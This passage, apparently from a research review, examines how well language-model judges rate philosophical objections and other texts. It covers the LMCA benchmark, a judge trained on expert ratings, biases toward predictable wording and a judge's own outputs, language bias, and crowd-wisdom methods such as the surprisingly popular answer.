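Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to philosophy. Reasoning may have become more useful by 2026. In a small evaluation reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had an error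 of 0.065 when it answered at once and 0.050 when it reasoned first. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025 because the evaluation used a different sample and procedure.

The 2026 release uses a different measure, the LMCA score. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, this is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in the ratings limits even the best possible judge to a score of about 85. By the same reasoning as for IBM's collection, a ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of about 0.85², or 0.72, compared with 0.59 for IBM's averages of ten crowd workers' ratings. In August 2026 the highest-scoring models were well below the ceiling, but Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach it about a year later.

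The best-known figure from the release, 73.6 for Claude Opus 5, is a score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, not on LMCA alone. The index gives LMCA a weight of 60% and two other tests 20% each. One checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent, and the other consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Neither involves judging arguments. The index has an estimated ceiling of 91. Perfect scores on the other two tests would contribute 40 points, so Opus 5 must have earned at least 33.6 points from LMCA, which means an LMCA score of at least 56.

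A judge that used only prevalence could score at most roughly the correlation between prevalence and the experts' ratings. If that correlation were 0.3, such a judge would score about 30, so Opus 5 would have to be using something else as well to reach its score of 56. If it were 0.6, prevalence alone would be enough. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation. Unlike the ranking error, the correlation measure also compares objections to different positions, so a model can raise its LMCA score by giving higher marks to objections against unpopular views, provided the experts also tend to rate those objections higher.

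### A judge trained on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to improve a judge model by training it on LMCA itself. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, had to rate each objection with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out its reasoning. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. For example, if it gave 60% to the digit 8 and 40% to the digit 3, its rating would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. This method gives the same result every time and needs no written reasoning from the experts, who had mostly supplied only scores.

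The researchers trained the model to match a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating of each objection, so training penalised small errors less than large ones. The curve also kept the model from splitting its probability between very low and very high digits to reach a middling average. The researchers used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

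They split the data into training and test objections in five ways and trained a separate judge on each split, with three passes through the training set. Each trained judge had a lower error on its test objections than the original model. Training closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. A longer run on one of the five splits showed that three passes were too few.

| Test objections, one split | Untrained | 3 passes | 12 passes |
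|---|---|---|---|
| English originals | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The 12-pass judge cut the error by about half after training on only 262 objections. That is too few examples to teach the model much philosophy. It could probably already distinguish many good objections from bad ones, and training probably taught it to use that ability when choosing a score.

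Most of the improvement came from objections that the experts considered worthless, with overall scores of 0.1 or less. One test set contained 58 of these written by language models and 42 written by people. The untrained judge gave the model-written ones 0.72 on average and scored 29% of them at 0.9 or more. It gave the human-written ones 0.62 on average and scored 10% of them at 0.9 or more. After training, the judge scored none of the 100 at 0.9 or more.

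The drop to zero is weaker evidence than the fall in ranking error. The average expert rating in the 2025 dataset was a little over 0.3, so a judge could stop giving very high scores simply by learning that most objections are bad. A uniform reduction in scores can't lower the ranking error.

The difference between 29% and 10% is harder to interpret. The untrained judge may have favored the fluent, confident prose of language models, which would be a form of familiarity bias. Model-written objections may also make more common points, but nobody counted how common they were. The difference may also come from how the dataset was built, as the researchers point out, because judge models helped to select the model-written objections. Cooper and colleagues generated many objections and kept some that the best judge models disagreed about and others that those judges rated highly, including some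 they rated highly by mistake. A worthless objection could therefore be in the dataset because a judge model had overrated it. The researchers call this selection fairly weak, and it wasn't aimed at Qwen, but the 29% probably still exaggerates how often a judge would overrate worthless objections that hadn't been selected this way. The percentages also come from small numbers, about 17 objections out of 58 and 4 out of 42.

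### What rewriting and translation can rule out

The researchers tested the trained judge on reworded versions of the objections. It kept its improvement over the original model, and its ratings were very close to those it gave the original wording. This suggests that it had not merely learned which phrases go with low scores.

On the Mandarin translations, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one on two of the five splits after three passes. On the one split trained for longer, 12 passes brought the error on translations down almost as far as the error on the English originals. Little of the English wording survives in Mandarin, so the judge can't have depended mainly on particular English phrases. Because the longer run covered only one split, it is unclear how reliably the improvement carries over.

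These tests can't show whether the judge scores objections by merit or by prevalence. Rewording or translating an objection doesn't change how common its point is, so a judge that scored only by prevalence would pass both tests perfectly.

Stable ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. The untrained judge's scores also hardly changed under rewriting, even though it gave worthless objections an average of 0.62 to 0.72. Whatever caused these high scores must have largely survived the rewriting. It could have been the point itself, the objection's apparent relevance or a confident structure.

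A more informative experiment would keep the objection word for word and change the position. Bob's reply about infinite well-being is a serious objection if Alice defends utilitarianism in general, but nearly irrelevant if she has limited herself to finite cases. The objection is equally common in both versions, so a judge that followed only prevalence would give it the same score both times. Researchers could build many such pairs by adding to a position a sentence that answers the objection in advance or sets it aside, and have experts confirm that the objection's merit has changed. This would show whether a judge responds to merit at all, but not whether it also favours common points. To test that, researchers would have to count how often people make each objection in LMCA and compare the judge's scores for equally good objections that differ in prevalence.

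### Style clues and one main rater

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also score well on LMCA by picking up on signs of who wrote an objection. They report that the model-written objections in the 2025 dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves, in a distinctive style, are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written an objection but could often guess, so an expectation that models write poor objections might have affected their scores too.

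Training on LMCA makes this worse because it lets a judge learn the clue. Rewriting all the objections in one style would help if it removed the traces of the original author. Leaving out the model-written objections would also help, but the difference between the researchers' own objections and other people's would remain.

The ratings also depend heavily on the care and philosophical views of Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 objections in the 2025 version and all but 16 of the 1,461 in the 2026 release. For many objections, the "experts' average" is therefore her rating alone. On the 52 objections that several people rated, her first scores differed from the group's final average by 0.123. Rechecking most of these scores before the discussion reduced the difference to 0.077. Many of the 2025 ratings were not rechecked in this way.

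Cooper also reviewed the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest judge models. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, and on the 52 shared objections she felt that rechecking had helped far more than seeing the models' judgments. But a review prompted by disagreement with a model is more likely to move a rating towards the model's than further away. If the models overrate familiar objections and this influenced the revisions, the dataset would understate the overrating. The dataset preserves Cooper's original ratings, so comparing the models with those would show how much difference the revisions make.

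## Whether judges favour wording they find easy to predict

A language model judging an argument assigns a probability to every token it reads, so it could score the argument higher because the wording is easy to predict. Rewording philosophical objections hardly changed one judge's scores, but this doesn't rule out the bias, because a reworded objection can be just as predictable as the original. To detect the bias, researchers have to measure how predictable the wording is and compare that with the scores.

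### From perplexity to a measure of bias

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. The perplexity is the inverse of this mean, or 4. If an unusual synonym with a probability of only 1/1000 replaces the last token, the product falls to 1/8000, the mean falls to 1/20, and the perplexity rises to 20. The synonym makes the perplexity five times as high without changing the meaning. In a longer text, a single word would affect the perplexity less.

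A judge that gives predictable texts higher scores isn't necessarily biased, since those texts may be better. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore looked at the judge's errors. They rescaled the model's scores and the human scores to have the same mean and range, then subtracted the human score from the model's for each text. They calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the text's log-probability. A correlation of 1 means that the more predictable a text is, the more the judge overrates it compared with people. A correlation of 0 means that its errors don't tend to rise or fall with predictability.

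### The first studies

Three studies that first appeared in 2024 showed that language models acting as judges favour wording they find easy to predict. None of the studies used arguments, and all the models they tested are now out of date.

Ohi and colleagues used two tasks, in which a program either turns a list of facts into English sentences or corrects grammatical errors. GPT-3.5 had a bias of 0.38 on the first task and 0.43 on the second, and Llama 2 13B had 0.17 and 0.21. OpenAI didn't release GPT-3.5's probabilities, so the researchers used Llama 2's for both judges. They also used the log-probability of the whole text, which falls as a text gets longer, so the results may partly reflect preferences about length.

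On the first task, both models were most biased when judging relevance (0.43 and 0.28) and next most when judging whether the sentences covered all the facts (0.40 and 0.24). GPT-3.5 was least biased on fluency (0.26). Relevance and coverage depend on how the text relates to the facts it is supposed to express. An argument's merit similarly depends on how its reasons relate to its conclusion, so judgments of merit may be more exposed to this bias than judgments of style.

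The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by changing the eight scored examples in each judge's prompt. They replaced the original random examples with texts on which the judge had been most biased, along with the human scores. On the fact-to-text task, Llama 2's bias fell from 0.17 to 0.02 and GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32. Both changes were just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-3.5's correlation with the human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.58. On grammar correction, the overall improvements were small and not significant.

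Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4 with human experts on 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. They grouped the summaries by the score they had received and calculated the average perplexity of each group, using a GPT-3 model. They did the same for the articles. These are the results for coherence:

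| Score | Summaries, grouped by GPT-4's score | Summaries, grouped by experts' score | Articles, grouped by GPT-4's score | Articles, grouped by experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Average perplexity fell by 2.81 between GPT-4's scores of 2 and 5, and by 0.44 between the experts' scores of 2 and 5. Some of this gap may come from how the raters used the scale, because a judge that gives few fives gives them to a more select group. Scale use less easily explains why GPT-4 gave higher coherence scores to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts' scores were unrelated to how predictable the article was.

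In the third study, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) investigated why judge models favour their own answers. They used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred another model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models.

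Mistaken votes probably inflate that figure. People preferred GPT-4's answer 1,960 times and the other answer 278 times. If GPT-4's answer was really better in about 2,000 of these pairs, and voters got 7% of them wrong, their mistakes would account for 140 of the 278. If GPT-4, as the judge, correctly chose its own answer in those 140 cases, it would look biased towards itself.

Wataoka and colleagues then sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so this test covered six small open models. Four of them favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the models were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, which usually includes a model's own writing.

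### The reply that predictable text is better

Clear writing uses expected words in an expected order, and muddled writing is often hard to predict. A judge that scores predictable text higher might therefore just be rewarding clarity.

Comparing the model's scores with human scores answers much of this objection. People should also give clearer text a higher score, so subtracting their score from the model's largely removes the effect of clarity. The remaining difference is the extra credit that only the model gives to predictable text. This difference may understate the model's bias, because human raters also seem to prefer typical text, and the subtraction removes any familiarity bias they share with the model.

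Noise in the human scores can also make a perfect judge look biased. Suppose that the true quality of some texts correlates 0.5 with their predictability, and that the human scores have a reliability of 0.59, the estimate for IBM's argument ratings. The human scores would then correlate only about 0.38 with predictability, while those of a perfect judge would correlate 0.5. If $r$ is the correlation between quality and predictability, $R$ is the reliability of the human scores, and both sets of scores have the same spread, the perfect judge's apparent bias is

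$$r\sqrt{\frac{1-\sqrt{R}}{2}}=0.5\sqrt{\frac{1-0.77}{2}}\approx 0.17.$$

That happens to equal Llama 2's bias on the fact-to-text task. This effect is unlikely to explain Llama 2's result, because it arises only when the judge is more reliable than the raters. When the judge is noisier, the error instead hides some of the bias. But the strongest models in 2026 could well be more reliable than a crowd of workers, so a study that finds this bias in them should first estimate how noisy the human scores are.

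Another approach is to compare texts of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers out of ten, then paired answers whose average scores were at most 0.25 apart. On difficult cases, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the decisions about which pairs were equal. Although inexpensive, this method would be a poor way to study familiarity bias. If GPT-5 and Gemini both overrate predictable text, they will rate a predictable answer as equal to a less predictable one that is better.

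### Judges from the same family as the writer

The problem of quality is easier to handle when several judges read the same text, because its quality is the same for all of them but each model assigns it different probabilities. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared chat answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments. No judge saw answers it had written.

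Measuring favouritism by how much a judge prefers its own family's answers can confuse bias with answer quality. By this measure, Qwen was strongly biased (0.160) and Yi was not biased at all (−0.004), but the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. Qwen's judge often chose Qwen's answers, as did the other judges.

Awuni and colleagues instead compared how much the Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers with how much the other three judges supported them. By this measure, the bias was 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7.

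Answers from a judge's own model family were much easier for it to predict. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

The researchers then estimated how much of the favouritism was associated with this difference. In a regression that controlled for answer quality, length and style, coming from the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.35 (a coefficient of 0.299). When they added the difference in log-probability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

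Familiarity may cause more or less than 61% of the favouritism. Coefficients in this type of regression can change when researchers add a variable, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. Something else, such as shared criteria for a good answer, could also make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be favoured. However, Awuni and colleagues calculated log-probabilities from only the first 400 characters of each answer, which makes them a noisy measure of the whole answer's familiarity. Controlling for a noisy measure removes too little of familiarity's effect, so familiarity could also account for some of the remaining 39%.

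The human ratings in this study support the view that answer quality doesn't explain the judges' preference for their own families. Two annotators agreed on which answer was better, or that neither was, in 266 of 400 pairs. For the 248 of these that the researchers could match to all four judges' verdicts, adding the human choice to the regression raised the family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. If answer quality explained the preference, the coefficient should have fallen.

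The judges were also unreliable. They chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers was reversed, and Gemma's judge did so in 78.8%. The analysis counted these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but probably hides some real favouritism.

### Self-preference at equal perplexity

If familiarity fully explained self-preference, a judge should treat its own work and other models' work alike whenever the two are equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) checked this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using tasks such as programming, where tests show whether an answer is right. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed work by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. All the work compared had failed, so a judge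 couldn't be favouring its own for being correct.

For nine open models, Pombal and colleagues calculated the ratio separately for the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. It was 1.48 for programming, so self-preference persisted there. It was 1.03 for medical chat, where the reference was a vote among models, and 0.94 for following simple instructions, which is indistinguishable from 1. But a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, and a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable ones in it.

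Whether a judge recognises its own work may also matter. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified a program as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. But a model might recognise its work by how predictable it is, so recognition and predictability may not be rival explanations.

Some apparent self-preference has nothing to do with familiarity. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to see that its own solution is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. This removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but on multiple-choice questions from many subjects, 7 of 11 models still had a significant preference for their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguished legitimate from harmful self-preference and found that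 the harmful kind persists when a model gets the task wrong.

### The same answer in another language

Translation changes how predictable a text is to a model without changing its point. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave judge models multiple-choice questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. The researchers prompted the judges to ignore the language, but most of them favoured English answers, including wrong ones.

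Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity to test whether this was a preference for predictable text. A bare answer can have high perplexity just because the model would have phrased its reply differently, so they first recorded how each model naturally answered the question and had GPT-4.1 rewrite both candidate answers in that style. They then calculated perplexity over only the words that stated the answer.

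The difference in perplexity correlated only modestly with the judges' choices, at about −0.3 to −0.4, so a linear fit would account for about 9% to 16% of the variation in those choices. Among pairs of answers with the same difference in perplexity, the answers' languages still helped to predict the choice. This extra effect was largest for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese.

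Perplexity therefore explains only part of the language bias, but the rest isn't necessarily prejudice against a language. A judge that performs poorly in Yoruba can't reliably tell whether a Yoruba answer is right, and may reasonably favour an answer in a language it handles better. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their perplexity figures are noisy, which would make the effect of language look larger than it is.

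### Writing and taste during training

Human preferences for typical text could affect a model both when it learns to write and when it acts as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested whether these two effects change together. They used two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had published a copy of the model after each stage of training. After pretraining, the models go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate example answers, and then direct preference optimisation, in which they learn from pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked. OLMo-2 has a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers.

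Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured surprise, the average of $-\log p$ per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They gave the measuring model the prompt before each story, because without it a one-word story, "Silence", had a surprise of 6.2, or a perplexity of almost 500.

Training made the writing more predictable. OLMo-2's stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising after training than before, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less, as measured by a model from the other family. Nearly all of that change had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

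To measure each version's taste, the researchers had it judge 200 pairs of stories written by models from the other family. They presented both stories, ended the prompt with "The more better response is Response", and measured the probabilities of A and B as the next token. They used this method because models that have only gone through pretraining can't reliably follow instructions to write a verdict. The grammatical error in the prompt was accidental, and a corrected version gave similar results on the two models they rechecked.

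Even a model that can't judge stories produces probabilities, so each version first had to pass a competence check. It had to prefer a story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of 60 pairs. The table gives these results and the slope relating each judge's choices to surprise, with length held constant. A negative slope means that the judge prefers predictable stories. For example, a slope of −0.057 means that a story with one more unit of surprise per token is 5.7 percentage points less likely to win.

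| Judge | Preferred the intact story | Slope on surprise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretraining only | 100% | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) |
| OLMo-2, fine-tuned | 97% | −0.048 (−0.11 to 0.01) |
| OLMo-2, preference-trained | 98% | −0.064 (−0.16 to 0.03) |
| OLMo-2, final | 98% | −0.069 (−0.18 to 0.03) |
| Zephyr, pretraining only | 97% | 0.024 (−0.01 to 0.06) |
| Zephyr, fine-tuned | 88% | 0.023 (−0.02 to 0.08) |
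| Zephyr, preference-trained | 98% | 0.076 (−0.03 to 0.20) |

Training hardly changed OLMo-2's slope and, if anything, moved Zephyr's away from predictable stories. With only ten prompts, a small shift could have been missed. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated that training could have raised the chance of choosing the more predictable story by at most 2.7 percentage points for an average pair, and by about 5 points for the most unequal pairs. OLMo-2's preference before training was only about 2.6 points for an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled it.

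The slopes are also confounded by training stage. The two stories in each pair came from different stages, and stories from later stages were more predictable, so a judge that favoured later stories for their quality would seem to favour predictability. When the researchers controlled for stage, using only the longer stories, the slopes for OLMo-2's preference-trained and final versions changed from negative to slightly positive. The researchers therefore don't claim to know whether any judge favours or disfavours predictable writing. They claim only that they found no growing preference for it.

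The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked which story was "more creative" instead of "better", both pretrained models still passed the competence check, but every later version failed. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled story in 87% of pairs. It may have taken "creative" to mean unusual, even if the story made no sense. Training also made both model families favour longer stories when asked about creativity.

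A cleaner experiment would use stories of equal quality from one model at one stage. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of producing them with Zephyr:

- Asking for an improbable story had no clear effect on predictability.
- Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, raised surprise by 0.77 on average. But the two researchers, reading without knowing which stories were which, gave four of these stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and all four ordinary ones 5.
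- Picking out ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable produced a smaller difference of 0.18. In the four pairs that differed most, two of the less predictable stories scored only 1 and 2.

The researchers read eight pairs of stories in the last two experiments and preferred the more predictable story in six. This is a tiny sample, but it supports the reply that predictable text is often better. A judge would be right to mark down one of the high-temperature stories, which described a river on a map and then asked why the river was missing from the map.

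### Rare words in a grammar test

A model can find a text unpredictable and still judge it correctly. White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP* with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical, but "Splicers weren't flounced" isn't, because you can't flounce somebody. They generated 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns, at three levels of word frequency from common to very rare.

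They measured the models' judgments in several ways. One is to calculate the probability of each whole sentence and count the model as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. Another is to ask the model about each sentence separately, "Is this grammatically acceptable?", and compare the probabilities of "Yes". Accuracy here is the average over all three levels, and the change is the percentage-point change in accuracy from common to very rare words.

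| Model | Sentence probability: accuracy | Change | Yes or no: accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3% | −1.4 | 82.7% | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | +1.7 | 85.1% | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6% | −1.6 | 85.9% | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4% | −2.6 | 81.1% | −1.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | −0.7 | 88.3% | −1.4 |

Rare words made the sentences much less probable but reduced accuracy only slightly. Among the six pretrained models that could do the yes-or-no task, the reduction averaged 2.8 points with that task and 1.5 points with sentence probabilities. On sentences that test whether a verb can go without its object, the reduction was 14.4 points with the yes-or-no task and 1.6 with sentence probabilities. Overall, however, Gemma 4 31B was slightly more sensitive to rarity with sentence probabilities than with the yes-or-no task.

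The instruction-tuned Gemma model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in only 58.9% of pairs, but got 88.3% right when asked about grammaticality. Its probabilities therefore greatly understate how well it can judge grammar. The same could happen with arguments, so researchers can't assume that a model will rate an argument poorly just because it assigns the wording a low probability.

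Some of the lost accuracy came from the sentences themselves. In patterns where models did worse with rare words, three native speakers also did worse. Excluding pairs they couldn't decide, they chose the right sentence 97.7% of the time when the words were common and 87.7% when they were very rare. The share of pairs they couldn't decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, often because they didn't know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended answer, the models' loss in these patterns fell from 6.7 to 4.2 points.

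Unlike the others, this test pairs sentences that use similarly rare words. It therefore measures whether rarity makes a judge less accurate, but not whether the judge favours a common sentence over a rare one.

### What would carry over to arguments

The studies of summaries and chat answers are the most relevant, since people use judge models on arguments in much the same way. Both kinds of text make several points in ordinary prose, and judge models favoured predictable examples of both more than people did. A judge model would probably also score an argument somewhat higher if it uses stock phrases. The size of that advantage is unknown. The 6.7 points in the panel study don't estimate it, because they measure favouritism between model families, only part of which correlated with predictability.

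The story experiment is less informative about arguments. A story has no conclusion for its sentences to support, and the two small models barely detected when a story didn't fit its prompt. Their preferences stayed steady, but this doesn't show that training would have as little effect on a much larger model's judgments of reasoning. Although the grammar test involves a question with a right answer, it suggests that unfamiliar words needn't prevent a model from applying a rule it knows. If that carries over to arguments, a strong judge should still be able to spot a bad inference in unusual wording, at least when it understands the words.

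None of these studies counted how often people make a given point, so they aren't direct evidence about prevalence. But common points are probably easier to predict. "The state may execute an innocent person" is predictable partly because the phrases are familiar and partly because readers expect that point in an essay against the death penalty. A judge that favours low perplexity would then favour common points to some extent, even when the wording is unfamiliar.

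Researchers could isolate the effect of wording by comparing paraphrases of the same argument. To isolate the effect of how common an argument is, they would have to compare common and rare arguments matched for merit and for perplexity, a measure of how hard the judge finds the text to predict. If the judge still preferred the common arguments, predictable wording alone couldn't explain the preference.

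Good writers would have to produce the less predictable paraphrases, because raising a model's temperature to generate them is liable to break the reasoning. Readers would then have to confirm that the paraphrases are as clear as the originals. Perplexity is also unavailable for many commercial models, because their developers don't release the probabilities needed to calculate it. To test those models as judges, researchers would have to use another model's perplexity, as Ohi and colleagues did for GPT-3.5.

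## What models know about popularity and how it sways them

A judge model could correct for an argument's popularity if it could estimate popularity separately from merit. Researchers have come closest to testing this by asking models both whether they agree with a statement and whether most people would.

### Two questions about one statement

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models both questions about 4,407 short statements. In an earlier survey, 2,046 people had answered the same questions, with about 23 people rating each statement. The statements, which weren't arguments, ranged from "A ball is round" to political claims and aphorisms such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Most of the models date from 2022 to 2024, but they include GPT-5.

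The researchers counted how often each model agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority's view. A score combining the two averaged 72% across the models, and the best model, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 82%. The median person scored 79%, and 25 of the 35 models scored lower than that.

A model's own answer differed from its prediction of most people's answer about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that 80% of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree (only 12 of 21 did). On "Life is not separate from death it only seems that way", 19 of the 35 models gave one answer for themselves and the opposite answer for most people. Models can therefore distinguish their own view from the popular one, at least sometimes.

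The scores don't show whether models do this in the right places. Each answer counts as correct if it matches the majority's view, so a model that always gave the same answer to both questions could still get a perfect score. A better test would compare the gap between a model's two answers with the gap between people's. For example, 86% of people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 95% thought that most others would agree. GPT-3.5 had the opposite gap, giving a 95% probability of agreeing and a 40% probability that most people would.

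Estimating how many people hold a view is harder than saying which side has the majority. Nguyen and colleagues treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. They gave each statement a score that was high if opinion was one-sided and most people could predict it. The best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores, and GPT-4o's at only 0.13. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 with each other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies a reliability of 0.75 for the full sample, so the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is about 0.87, roughly twice what the best models achieved.

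The method may be part of the problem. Many models gave "yes" a probability near 0 or 1 even when people were divided, perhaps because training after pretraining pushes models towards a single answer. If asked for a percentage, a model that almost always answers "yes" might still estimate that 60% of people agree. Nguyen and colleagues didn't ask for percentages, though they mention that this has worked comparatively well in other research.

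All of this concerns consensus. A model could correctly report that most Americans favour the death penalty without being able to estimate how many of them mention its cost. To test this, researchers could ask models what share of the arguments for banning homeschooling are about social skills and compare the answers with the counts by Bar-Haim and colleagues.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

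Someone who knows what others believe can help find truths that the majority misses. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The *surprisingly popular* answer is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 80 of 100 people vote yes and expect 95% of the group to agree with them. The other 20 know about Harrisburg, but they also know that most people don't, so they predict that 80% will vote yes. These numbers come from *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026). The average prediction for yes is

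$$0.8\times 95\%+0.2\times 80\%=92\%.$$

"No" got 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer even though 80% voted "yes."

The method can also favour the majority answer. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, most people correctly said "yes", and "yes" got more votes than predicted. A hypothetical example shows why correct answers tend to get more votes than predicted. In it, 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say "yes" if it weren't. People who know these percentages but aren't sure which case they are in will predict something between the two. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60% will say "yes", which is below the average prediction, so "no" will get more votes than predicted.

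Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge.

The method works only if some people know the answer and realise that others don't. It might work for the question of whether executions cost less than life imprisonment, since people who have read the cost studies probably know that many others assume executions are cheaper. Researchers could also use it to judge an argument's merit by asking raters whether the argument is good and how many others will say so. The jury argument against capital punishment would do well if the people who see its point expect few others to.

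### Trials with language models

The results with language models have mostly been disappointing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models yes-or-no questions, 25 times each, and had them predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. They compared the surprisingly popular rule with a majority vote and three other ways of combining answers. None of the five methods consistently beat a single answer from a model. On 100 factual questions, applying the rule to repeated answers from one model scored between 1.1 points worse and 2.2 points better than a majority vote, a difference of one or two questions. The paper contradicts itself on a set of 35 expert-level questions. Its main text reports that the rule favored wrong answers, while its appendix reports large gains.

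The rule probably failed because models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves no well-informed minority to find. Some of this agreement has nothing to do with knowledge. When the researchers showed models a string of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, agreement between some pairs reached a κ of 0.35, where chance would give zero.

The models were better at predicting one another's votes than at identifying the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues see this as a separation between predicting opinion and checking facts. But the result isn't evidence that models know what *people* think. A model could do well at this task just by assuming that other models will answer as it does.

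Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculated the expected votes from correlations between models' answers instead of asking the models for predictions. They simulated four models that were right 60% to 90% of the time on questions with two options. The surprisingly popular rule was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. In one example of how the rule can fail, two models are always right and two guess. If both guesses are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. The rule then picks the wrong answer, because the two models that are always right always agree with each other, which makes their answer the more expected one.

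But the simulated models made their mistakes independently, so they had no shared misconceptions for the rule to correct. On real data, Ai and colleagues got better results by inverting the rule. With two options, the inverted rule amounts to adding the expected votes to the actual ones instead of subtracting them. It beat a majority vote by 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points on three datasets.

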